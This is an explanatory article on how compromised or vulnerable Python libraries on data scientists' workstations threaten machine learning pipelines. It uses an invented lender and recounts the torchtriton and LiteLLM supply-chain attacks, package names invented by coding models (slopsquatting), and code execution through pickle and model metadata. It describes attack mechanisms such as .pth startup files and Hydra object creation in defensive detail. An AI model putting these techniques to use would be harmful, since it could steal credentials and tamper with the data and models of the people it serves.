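# How insecure code libraries on data scientists' workstations compromise machine learning pipelines

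## The pipeline, the workstation and the libraries they run

A machine learning pipeline is the chain of data, code, jobs and services that turns raw records into predictions from a deployed model. Data scientists build much of it from libraries, which are collections of reusable code that programs load. Most of these libraries come from outside the organisation, and data scientists often install them on the same workstation they use to open customer records and develop models. An attacker who plants hostile code in a library, or exploits a flaw in one, may therefore reach the data and models without attacking the pipeline's servers directly. This is a problem in software supply-chain security, the study of risks that enter a system through other people's code and tools.

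*PRAISE* (2026), a guide to running published AI models for scientists who do not program, distinguishes a library, a collection of functions written for a general purpose, from a package, the unit in which people distribute and install the library. In Python, for example, the pandas library handles tables and NumPy handles arrays of numbers. The main public source of Python packages is the Python Package Index (PyPI), which hosted 627,810 projects when *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) surveyed it. Anyone who passes basic registration and email verification can publish there.

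### One lender, one loan application

The example here is an invented consumer lender with 200 data scientists and a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. Its design follows *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which FinRegLab, a US research nonprofit, drew up from discussions with banks.

An applicant earns $5,000 a month, pays $1,500 a month on existing debts, and asks for a loan that would add $500 a month. The application and the applicant's credit bureau record go into the customer data store. Feature code reads them and computes features, the model's input values. One feature is the ratio of debt payments to income, here (1,500 + 500) / 5,000 = 0.40. Others include a summary of payment history, the share of available credit in use, and the number of recently opened accounts.

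The serving system, which answers live requests, has already loaded the current model file from the model registry, where the lender keeps models approved for use. It passes the features to the model, gets back a predicted risk of default, and converts that into a score, with higher scores meaning lower risk. The lender approves applicants who score 700 or above, declines those below 600, and sends the rest for further analysis (FinRegLab's illustrative cut-offs). This applicant scores 712 and gets the loan.

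The same application later passes through the pipeline again as a training example. Once the lender knows whether the borrower repaid, it joins that outcome to the features and adds one row to the training dataset. From time to time, a training job fits a new model to the whole dataset and writes a new model file, which enters the registry after validation. FinRegLab calls this offline or batch learning, in which the model stays fixed until developers deploy a revised one, and describes it as the norm for bank underwriting. An altered row in the dataset therefore has no effect on decisions until the next training job, whereas altered feature code in the serving system affects the next applicant.

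We also assume that the lender runs the same feature code in training and in serving. Many lenders do not, because older infrastructure usually forces staff to re-code scoring logic by hand when they move it between systems. Sharing the code avoids copying errors, but one bad edit can then affect both training and serving.

### What a workstation holds

The lender's data scientists work on laptops, virtual desktops and hosted notebooks. A notebook is a document that mixes code, results and commentary, and lets its user run the code piece by piece. A typical workstation holds notebooks, extracts from the customer data store, and saved credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open the data store, the code repository, the training service and the registry).

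In *Securing the machine learning supply chain*, Newman imagines a breach that begins in a notebook with a live connection to a production database. Newman also describes habits that make it hard to track what software such a machine runs. People install packages from a notebook cell without specifying a version, the notebook may not be under version control, and the environment ends up with software from several sources. Newman works for Chainguard, a security vendor, and gives no figures for how common these habits are, though most data scientists would recognize them.

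The problem remains when the notebook moves to a server. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), a study of bugs in Jupyter notebooks, notes that Jupyter's designers had a single local user in mind, while many organisations now run it on corporate networks, in the cloud or on shared platforms. Jupyter's own developers warn that anyone with access to the server can run arbitrary code.

There are some measurements of saved credentials, though not of data scientists' credentials in particular. After the Shai-Hulud campaign, which spread through hijacked packages, the security company GitGuardian analysed 6,943 compromised machines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid, and that each live secret was stored in roughly eight places on the same machine. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) adds that 44%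 of the machines held more than ten secrets. But 59% of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal workstations, so the figures are at best a rough guide to what an attacker would find at the lender. The eightfold copying is perhaps more useful to know about, because it suggests that deleting one saved copy of a password probably doesn't remove the password from the machine.

A library can reach all of this because it runs inside the user's own process, the running program that the operating system treats as one unit. According to Microsoft, Windows creates an access token when a user logs on, which records the user's identity and privileges, and every process run on that user's behalf carries a copy. Linux and macOS also tie a process's permissions to a user account. A chart library loaded into a data scientist's Python process therefore has the same permissions as the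 data scientist's own code, and can open the customer extract.

Ordinary sandboxing, which restricts what a process may do, does not draw that line either. *Threadbox* (2025), a proposal for sandboxing parts of a program separately, explains that a process-level sandbox must grant every part the union of the permissions that any part needs. (Nor do Python's virtual environments help. They keep versions of packages apart, not permissions.)

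Importing a Python library runs its initialisation code. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes how this code can read files, use the network and start other processes before the user's program has called any of the library's functions.

### Dependencies

A dependency is a library that a program or another library needs. Suppose the code for the lender's default model requires two libraries, pandas for tables and scikit-learn for fitting models. These are its direct dependencies. Each needs further packages, called indirect (or transitive) dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically.

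```
default-model
├── pandas 2.3.3
│   ├── numpy
│   ├── python-dateutil
│   │   └── six
│   ├── pytz
│   └── tzdata
└── scikit-learn
    ├── numpy (shared with pandas)
    ├── scipy
    ├── joblib
    ├── narwhals
    └── threadpoolctl
```

The upper branch follows the requirements that pandas publishes for that version, except that the link from python-dateutil to six comes from package metadata on the code-browsing site Searchfox. The lower branch follows scikit-learn's list. The data scientist named two packages but installed eleven, and may never have heard of the one called six. The tree also changes over time and differs between machines. The current pandas *Installation* guide no longer lists pytz as a requirement, and it lists tzdata only for Windows and for a version of Python that runs in web browsers.

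This is a small tree by the standards of other languages. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) sampled 50 popular packages from each of ten package collections. The PyPI packages averaged 4.2 direct and 6.1 indirect dependencies, against 5.4 and 74.9 for Maven, the main collection for Java. Some PyPI packages have far more than the average, and Mahon and colleagues found one with 49 dependencies stacked 22 levels deep. The number of people who can publish these packages arguably matters more than the number of packages, because the lender relies on those people. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) traced 39 Python libraries to 88 indirect packages controlled by 128 PyPI accounts. Anyone who takes over one of those accounts can publish code that other people's machines will install.

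Even a complete dependency tree omits the compiled libraries, written in other languages, that Python packages can contain. The packager copies these libraries in from an operating system's collection. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) describes a standard tool for this copying and reports that about half of the packages that ship such third-party files use custom scripts instead. The copied library stays at its old version until the packager publishes a new release.

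### Three senses of "insecure library"

People call a library insecure for at least three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

A *vulnerable library* has an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. Chen and Li give the example of datamodel-code-generator, a tool that writes Python code from a data description. It copied one value from the description into the generated code without checking it, so an attacker who controlled the description could insert a statement that ran when someone later imported that code. The tool's developers fixed the flaw by validating the value.

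Mahon and colleagues measured how widely known flaws spread through dependencies. Let *S* be the set of versions of a dependency that a package will accept, and *V* the set of versions with a known flaw. If *S* ⊆ *V*, every successful installation brings in a flawed version. If *S* only partly overlaps with *V*, an installation may bring one in. Of 378,573 packages, 4,655 (about 1%) were guaranteed to install a flawed version and 141,044 (about 37%) could install one. The share that actually do so may be well below 37%, because a package that permits an old version will often get a new one. The count of guaranteed cases is probably low, because the study checked only 67 known flaws. Neither figure measures whether an attacker could reach the flaw in practice.

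A *malicious release* is a version of a package that contains code meant to do harm. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, keeps a public database of malicious packages. Among other criteria, it counts a package as malicious if installing or using it would require incident response because of a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. According to the project description, the database includes packages published through account takeover but excludes reports of ordinary vulnerabilities.

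Some libraries are *unsafe by design* when they load untrusted files. Pickle, Python's standard module for saving objects to disk, can execute code while it loads a file, and according to its documentation, users should load only data they trust. No update will fix this, because the module is working as intended. At the lender, the malicious file might be a model that a data scientist downloaded.

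These categories may not fit a sound library that attackers have hijacked. LiteLLM is a widely used library that gives programs a common interface to many language models. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release versions of it that collected credentials. Datadog Security Labs stresses that the attackers compromised the project itself rather than publishing a lookalike package.

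Labels such as "trustworthy" and "malicious" work better for individual releases than for whole libraries. LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were malicious but the project's legitimate releases were not, so a label for the whole library would have to be both. The scan in OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* returned a malicious-package entry for LiteLLM alongside several security advisories about the same compromise. A lender that files all of these under "vulnerabilities" could easily miss the difference between a malicious release and a vulnerable one.

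Vulnerable and malicious libraries require different responses. The usual response to a vulnerable library is to install the newest version promptly, but during the LiteLLM hijack the newest version was the malicious one. Replacing a vulnerable library before anyone exploits it prevents the harm, whereas a malicious release that has already run may have stolen credentials before it is removed. Datadog therefore advises treating all credentials on any machine that installed one of the malicious LiteLLM versions as exposed.

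The attack could also reach people who had not chosen LiteLLM. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the person who discovered the attack was testing a code editor plugin that pulled in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency.

### Four conditions for a successful attack

An attack through a library succeeds only if hostile code reaches a machine, runs there, finds useful access, and reads or changes something that matters.

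Chen and Li similarly distinguish *selection*, which determines the package an import will load, from *activation*, when that package's code executes. Malicious code can arrive in a package release or inside a pickled data file. A vulnerable library may have been on the workstation for years without causing harm before an input crafted to exploit it arrives.

The campaign that hit LiteLLM shows how much the first two conditions can reduce the number of victims. The attackers had earlier hijacked trivy-action, a component that runs a security scanner in automated build systems. GitGuardian examined 30,353 code repositories that used it and found 474 that had run a malicious version. These repositories referred to the component by a movable label rather than an exact revision, and ran it within a window of about twelve hours. GitGuardian could not see private repositories, so the true total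 is higher. The malicious code in LiteLLM illustrates the third condition. GitGuardian's tests found that on build servers it generally could not collect the most sensitive secrets unless someone had set them as environment variables (named settings that a process can read). The code ran on these servers but had less access there than on personal machines, which it seems to have been written for.

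The small share of repositories hit should give the lender little comfort. If, for illustration, each of its 200 workstations independently had a 1% chance per year of running hostile code, the probability of at least one such event in a year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chances are not actually independent, because colleagues install the same packages. That overlap lowers the chance that anything happens in a given year, but raises the number of workstations affected when something does.

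The fourth condition, reading or changing something that matters, corresponds to two properties the lender wants to protect. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people and programs can read information. *Integrity* means that data, code and models change only in authorised ways. Security texts usually add availability, meaning that a system works when its users need it, but theft and tampering are the main concerns here.

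*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) applies these properties to training data, features and models, and describes each user's access to each asset as none, read or write. Hostile code on a workstation starts with the data scientist's access. It can expose every record in the customer extract if it can read the file, and write access to the feature code lets it halve every later applicant's debt-to-income ratio, for example from 0.40 to 0.20, even if the attacker never sees a customer's name. An attacker who can only read a saved credential may still be able to use it to log in elsewhere and make changes.

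## Malicious releases of trusted libraries

An attacker has four main ways to get a malicious release installed on the lender's workstations. They differ in how much of the real project the attacker controls.

The simplest method is a *lookalike name*, often called typosquatting. The attacker registers a new project whose name resembles a popular one and waits for people to install it by mistake. Such mistakes are easy in Python because a package's name can differ from the name used to import it. For example, `import sklearn` requires the package scikit-learn, and `import cv2` requires opencv-python. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the index arrives as a brand-new package, often with a lookalike name. People create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, and the index relies on outside researchers to scan them.

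*Dependency confusion* exploits installers that look for packages in more than one place. Many organisations keep private packages on their own index. If an attacker uploads a package to PyPI with the same name as a private one, the installer may fetch the attacker's package instead. The security researcher Alex Birsan described the technique in *Dependency Confusion* (2021), after using it to run harmless test code inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft.

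An attacker with a stolen publishing credential can upload a malicious release under the project's real name without necessarily changing its source code or build process. Alternatively, the attacker can subvert the build system so that it produces an altered release, which the project then signs and publishes as usual.

Careful typing protects against lookalike packages, and a correctly configured installer protects against dependency confusion. Neither protects against the other two attacks, in which the data scientist requests the correct package from the correct source but still receives malware.

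### When package code runs

A package's code can run during installation, when a program imports it, or whenever Python starts.

A package's format determines whether installing it runs any code. The installer must build a source distribution, and building can run a script that the package supplies. A wheel is an archive that the publisher has already built, so the installer only copies its files into a folder called site-packages.

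Malicious code usually runs when a program imports the library, because importing runs the library's initialisation code. In a large library with many modules, however, code hidden in one module runs only if a program imports that module.

Startup is the most dangerous of the three. When Python starts, it reads every `.pth` file in site-packages. These files mostly tell Python where else to look for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import statement. It then tries to import a module called `sitecustomize`, which administrators use for local settings. A package that installs either kind of file gets its code run every time Python starts, even if nobody imports the package. Snyk points out that pip (Python's standard installer) and code editors can trigger this by starting Python in the background. Opening a notebook would also trigger it. Python's maintainers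 have acknowledged the risk.

A startup file affects only the copies of Python that read its folder. Keeping each project in its own virtual environment therefore limits when the malicious code runs, but not what it has permission to do.

### torchtriton, December 2022

PyTorch is a library for building neural networks. Besides its stable releases, the project publishes a nightly build for people who want the latest changes, and in 2022 it kept the nightly packages on its own index. The nightly build required a package called torchtriton, a name PyTorch had not registered on PyPI. In December 2022, somebody else registered it there.

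Data scientists installed PyTorch's nightly build with pip, using PyTorch's package index in addition to the default index, PyPI. The build required a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own index. An attacker had uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead.

PyTorch attributes this to PyPI taking precedence over other indexes. According to pip's documentation, however, pip checks every index it has been given, in no particular order, and takes the best match by version number. If that is right, an attacker can get the fake package installed by giving it a high version number. On both accounts, the underlying problem is that the requirement specified a name but not the index it should come from.

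PyTorch warned everyone who had used pip to install its nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December. Its developers learned of the malicious package at about 16:40 GMT on the 30th, so the exposure lasted up to about five days. The notice gives no download count. The package's malicious code ran only when someone imported the `triton` module, which PyTorch does not do by default, so probably far fewer machines ran the code than installed the package. Where it ran, it uploaded environment variables, login keys and files from the user's home folder.

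PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder under that name on PyPI, which fixed the problem for that one package. The lender would have the same problem with any private package, such as one called `lender-features`, if its installers also search PyPI and nobody has reserved the name there.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

The first LiteLLM compromise began in another project, Trivy, an open-source scanner maintained by Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Akamai (2026) reports that the attackers stole an access token about three weeks before the attack became public, by exploiting a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and according to SOCRadar the attackers kept some of their access.

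They used it on 19 March. Within a few minutes they redirected 76 of trivy-action's 77 version labels to malicious code and published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. Trivy's release process then sent that version out through its usual channels, including Linux packages, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy, a tool that scans for security flaws. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* found that the scan script installed the newest version of Trivy, so the build picked up the malicious one. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that every step of the build shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and elsewhere. Trivy did not need these credentials to scan for flaws, but the shared environment let the malicious version steal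 them.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two releases directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they appear to have bypassed the official build process, and the company found no malicious code in the main branch of its source. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code was in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server, a service that passes requests on to language models, and ran only when a program imported that part of the library. Version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later with the same code and an added `.pth` file, which ran the code whenever Python started in the affected environment. Both versions sent the stolen credentials to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the company.

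The malware in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 needed an import to run, and FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) concludes that people who used LiteLLM without the proxy were safe from that version. FutureSearch also found that the startup file in version 1.82.8 could run during the `pip install` command itself. PyPI's statement that the malware "ran on install" is therefore close to accurate only for 1.82.8. An investigator at the lender would need to know which version a workstation had received.

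The sources disagree much more about how long the releases were available and how many people downloaded them. In *LiteLLM Hack*, Willison (2026) cites a count that Daniel Hnyk made from PyPI's public download data.

| Account | Time on PyPI | Downloads | Downloads per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | none given | |
| FutureSearch and Willison | 46 minutes | 46,996 | about 1,020 |
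| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 | about 780 |

We calculated the last column by division. It suggests that the two download counts are compatible and differ mostly because they cover windows of different lengths. PyPI's figures are also consistent with each other. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, and PyPI's staff estimate that 40–50% of them fetch the latest version rather than a fixed one, which would give 680 to 850 downloads of a new release per minute. PyPI's staff also imposed the quarantine, so their timing should probably be given the most weight, but none of the accounts explains why the other windows are so much shorter. The lender should use a generous window when it checks its own machines, such as the 10:39 to 16:00 UTC that LiteLLM recommends.

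None of these counts is a number of victims. Automated build servers download the same package repeatedly, and some downloads never run.

FutureSearch also found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version, including 1,671 that placed no limit on the version. The other 283 packages excluded both malicious releases.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

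After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It separated the build steps and adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts short-lived tokens from an approved build system instead of a permanent password. With no permanent publishing password to steal, the October attacker took over the build system.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, who work for LiteLLM, set out the sequence:

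1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that write code. Staff quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation. They never revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The agents needed a token to propose changes to code, and the one they had belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation, with no narrower limits on what it could do. It also let its holder make sensitive changes without a second login check.
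3. The attacker added code to internal repositories that made LiteLLM's own automated workflows send out the secrets they held. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker then tried to make the release repository fetch its package from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.
5. A release normally required one engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Staff had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get fixes out faster, and any two engineers could now do it between them. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

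LiteLLM's pipeline did the rest. In the words of LiteLLM's later summary, it "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0.

An outside investigation supports part of this account. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found that workflows designed to steal secrets had run in LiteLLM's repository eleven days before the release, which matches the date of 10 October. But LiteLLM at first believed that the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of a LiteLLM deployment exposed to the internet, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post written at the time on the Korean PyTorch forum. Jensen and Wang say that some of the early statements were wrong and that their account replaces them.

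Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the release with LiteLLM's repository and found one extra line in the build settings, which copied a folder of malicious files into the finished package. Neither the line nor the folder appeared in any public commit. The wheels for Linux, macOS and Windows all contained the files. One was a `.pth` file that launched a credential stealer. Another was a `sitecustomize` module that started a background program, which reran the stealer every hour and fetched more code from the attacker. Both files ran when Python started, so a data scientist could trigger them without using LiteLLM.

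The release went up at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and PyPI froze it by 13:23, an hour and three-quarters later. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, rounds this to two hours and reports the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The official Docker image had been safe in March, but this time the attacker's version also went out as a Docker image, which is a program bundled with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM took until 14:20 to remove the images because it had to wake the people who had access to the registry that hosted them.

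The hardening after March seems to have had some effect. The approval rules on the release repository stopped the attacker's first attempt and forced a noisier one, but they failed because the owner's account could turn them off. Jensen and Wang concede that the same account could have removed the physical-device rule too, so keeping that rule in place might not have prevented the release. Revoking the master key in May would have closed the route the attacker used.

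### Other cases, and who was responsible

The March attackers also compromised telnyx, a library for telephone services. PyPI traces telnyx's two malicious releases of 27 March to the same token exposure through Trivy. The releases ran at import, searched for credentials and sensitive files, and stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. In May, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the library for calling Mistral's models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code ran at import, and the wider campaign, nicknamed Mini Shai-Hulud, hit over 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, but only two on PyPI.

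Researchers attribute the March campaign to a group called TeamPCP. The attackers defaced Aqua Security's repositories with the group's name and used its initials in file names, but this is weak evidence on its own because anyone can copy a name. Better evidence is Datadog's finding that the telnyx malware encrypted stolen data with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware. A copycat could reuse that key but would gain little from the theft, because reading the stolen data requires the matching private key.

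TeamPCP denied responsibility for a compromise of xinference, a library for running models. Both a criminal group's denial and a signature left in the code are weak evidence of who carried out an attack. Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP, and describes the October attacker as unidentified. The charges are unproven and do not establish who carried out any particular release.

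### When an AI agent chooses the package

So far, a person has chosen the package, either directly or through a list of dependencies they wrote. AI coding agents now make some of these choices. They write a program, decide which libraries it needs, install them and run the program, sometimes without anyone reading the libraries' names.

Language models sometimes invent packages that do not exist. This is usually harmless because the installation fails, but an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register them, a form of lookalike attack called slopsquatting. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended did not exist. In total, the models invented more than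 205,000 distinct names.

An attacker cannot register every invented name, so it matters whether models repeat the same ones. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. Of those names, 43% came back every time and 39% never came back. The repeated names are the useful ones to an attacker, who can find them by asking a model the same questions that programmers ask.

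There is some evidence that people would install such a package. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models often recommended installing `huggingface-cli`, which is a command but was not the name of a package. Lanyado registered an empty package under that name, and *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024) reported that it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

The models in these studies are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer names. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna et al., 2025) found that models with higher scores on a standard coding test invented names less often. But heavier use increases the number of invented names. Suppose the agents of the lender's 200 data scientists each choose five new packages a week. A rate of 5.2% would produce 52 invented names a week. A rate of 0.1% would still produce about one, and the lender would be relying on nobody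 having registered it.

Better models do not protect against a hijacked library. An agent that never invented a package name could still have installed LiteLLM 1.107.0, because that version was a real release of the intended package.

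## Libraries that run code hidden in data and model files

A data scientist who installs only genuine packages can still run an attacker's code by opening a file. Some widely used libraries run instructions stored in the data and model files they load, either because the file format works that way or because the library has a flaw. Checks on packages will miss this code because it arrives in the file.

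### How pickle rebuilds an object

Serialization converts an object in a program's memory into a sequence of bytes, and deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. At the lender, the training job serializes the fitted default model into a model file, and the serving system deserializes it. Data scientists also serialize objects whenever they save a half-processed table or send a colleague a model to try.

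Numbers and text are easy to write down as bytes. A fitted scikit-learn model is harder, because it belongs to a particular class and contains settings, arrays of coefficients and perhaps other objects. Python's pickle module deals with this by writing a short program that reconstructs the object, as Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains. In plain English, the program for a simple model looks roughly like this:

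```
find the class LogisticRegression in scikit-learn
create an empty object of that class
read the saved settings and coefficients
attach them to the object
return the object
```

To load some objects, such as NumPy arrays, pickle imports a function named in the pickle file and calls it with arguments from the file. By default, pickle does not restrict which function this can be, so an attacker can write a file that names a function for running operating-system commands. Pickle calls the function during loading, so checking afterwards that the object is a proper model is too late. The code runs with the data scientist's permissions. The file may also return a working model, in which case the user sees nothing wrong.

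People often load pickles without realising it. PyTorch's usual file format contains a pickle. The joblib library, one of the eleven packages in the lender's dependency tree, also relies on pickle, and pandas and NumPy can both load pickled files.

### Formats that store only numbers

Safetensors is a format from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts over 2.1 million shared models. A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and a header that gives each array's name, type, shape and position. The header can also hold descriptive text, called metadata. To load the file, a program copies the numbers into arrays of the right shape, without calling any function named in the file.

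The drawback is that the file does not contain the model's structure, so the user has to get the code that defines the model from somewhere else and load the numbers into it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that this only moves the risk to that code, which is as dangerous as a pickle if it comes from an unverified source. PyTorch's weights-only option, now its default, has the same drawback. It still reads a pickle but accepts only arrays and basic types.

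Other formats fall in between. ONNX describes a model as a graph of operations from a fixed list. The scikit-learn documentation calls it the most secure choice but recommends it only for making predictions, and many scikit-learn models have no ONNX equivalent. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can save a model as JSON (a plain-text data format) without any code, because all its models share one basic structure. But its documentation recommends pickle to users who also need to keep the training settings. The lender could therefore serve its default model from an ONNX file and still have pickle files across the workstations where people experiment.

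### Metadata that ran as code

Loading a file cannot run an attacker's code if the file contains no instructions and the library that reads it never treats its contents as instructions. The file may still contain a bad model. A data-only format can guarantee only the first condition. The second depends on every library that handles the contents, so the format alone does not make a file safe to load.

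Unit 42 found three libraries that treated a model's metadata as instructions: NeMo, NVIDIA's library for building AI models; Uni2TS, a forecasting library from Salesforce; and FlexTok, an image library from researchers at Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. All three passed the metadata to Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra has a function that creates an object from its name and some arguments. The developers expected the metadata to name classes in their own libraries, but Hydra accepted the name of any function, including Python's built-in function for executing text as code. This is essentially the same weakness as pickle's, although these files contained no program.

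The metadata reached Hydra by a different route in each library:

- A NeMo model file is an archive with a settings file and a weights file inside. NeMo passed the settings to Hydra without checking them. The flaw appears to have existed since at least 2020.
- Uni2TS loads its weights only from safetensors files. The dangerous settings were in a separate JSON file stored beside the weights.
- FlexTok could read settings from the metadata of the safetensors file itself. It decoded them with a Python function that accepts only plain values and does not execute code, which was a sensible precaution, and then gave the result to Hydra.

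NVIDIA fixed the flaw in NeMo 2.3.2. The new version checks that each name begins with an approved library, then imports the object and checks what it is. Both checks are necessary because NeMo's own modules import system functions, so a name that begins with "nemo" can still lead to one of them. Salesforce and the FlexTok researchers also added lists of permitted classes or modules in mid-2025. Hydra's developers instead wrote a list of forbidden names, which Unit 42 found easy to get around because the same function is often available under several names. As of January 2026, no Hydra release included the list, and Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on the list alone.

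Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws as of December 2025. It is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a product that detects such files and so has a reason to stress the danger, but NVIDIA and Salesforce confirmed the flaws and rated them as high severity. Unit 42 also counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra. A library is at risk only if it passes settings from an untrusted file to the function that creates objects.

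JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) gives an example closer to the lender's daily work. In MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments and managing models, one of the settings files specifies the column that a model should predict. If the dataset had no such column, MLflow displayed an error message that included the name exactly as written. An attacker could replace the name with web-page code, which would then run in JupyterLab, a common notebook program. That code could add a new cell to the notebook and execute Python, giving the attacker access to the data scientist's files.

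A file that contains only data can also do damage, even if the library runs nothing in it. JFrog found that MLeap, a library for deploying models, unpacked zipped models without checking the file paths inside them. A malicious archive could therefore overwrite files elsewhere on the machine, possibly including one that another program would later run.

### Six flaws in "safe" loading

Digregorio and colleagues reviewed how five popular frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) save and load models. Most of the options they reviewed either allow code to run by design or leave out part of the model. Two were advertised as storing a complete model and loading it securely: the safe mode in Keras, a library for neural networks, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both describe the model's structure in JSON.

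The researchers read the source code of both by hand and found six previously unknown flaws. Each let a crafted model file run code when someone loaded it.

| Library | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A file could name functions from outside Keras as layers of the model | Version 3.9 accepts only trusted modules |
| Keras | A file could call Keras's internal functions, including one that turned safe mode off | Keras now checks the type of each object and blocks some internal functions |
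| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format, and Keras gave no warning | Version 3.11.3 extends safe mode to those files |
| Skops | Skops checked an object's stated type but not the field that selected what to access | Version 0.12.0 checks the type against the real object and shows users the field |
| Skops | Skops checked a function's full name but used only the last part of it | Version 0.12.0 requires the expected module name |
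| Skops | When creating a model's description page, Skops silently used joblib for files not in its own format | Version 0.13.0 asks for the user's explicit permission |

JSON cannot contain executable code, but both libraries used it as instructions for creating Python objects and calling functions. A library has to check more when its format can describe more kinds of model, and each of these flaws was a gap in the checking. Skops relies on users to review and approve any type that is not trusted by default, but two of its flaws meant that even a careful reviewer could have approved a harmless-looking name while the library used something else.

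The Skops developers worked with the researchers on the fixes, but Google's security team, which handles such reports for Keras, marked the library's HDF5 flaw as infeasible to fix. The team also said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway. Both responses seem reasonable. Extending safe mode to old files removes a very easy attack, but Google's wider point, that "models are code", is the better guide for someone deciding whether to open a stranger's model.

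A fix protects only the people who install it. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads of Keras in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out in March 2025. The new version was downloaded most, but the next two most downloaded versions were both from 2023, with about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Automated servers probably account for many of these downloads, so the figures are only weak evidence that people upgrade slowly.

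### How users interpret "safe"

The same researchers surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. They showed participants short scripts that loaded a shared model with the protective option on or off, and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one. They did not mention that the study was about security.

With Keras, average comfort rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of people worried about the model running arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. Half of those eight were cybersecurity specialists, so only 4 of the 44 non-specialists were still worried. With PyTorch, the weights-only option raised average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0 and reduced the number worried from 28 to 13.

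Some of this extra comfort is justified, since both options block the simplest attacks. With the protection off, however, both libraries allow a file to run any code, yet 44 people worried about Keras and only 28 about PyTorch. The option names may explain part of this difference, because setting "safe mode" to false sounds more dangerous than setting "weights only" to false.

The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and professional contacts, and they call the results indicative. The survey also measured how people felt about a script, which may differ from what they do when a deadline is close and a model is available only as a pickle file.

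### How common unsafe practices are

NVIDIA's AI Red Team analysed about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks run on the data science competition site Kaggle between April 2020 and August 2023. It found almost 5,000 direct imports of pickle, compared with nine of ONNX. In over 45,000 other cases, pandas, joblib or NumPy loaded pickled files, so searching code for the word "pickle" would miss most of the use. The files also contained more than 140 working credentials in plain text, and misspelled imports such as `panda`, the kind of mistake that lookalike packages exploit.

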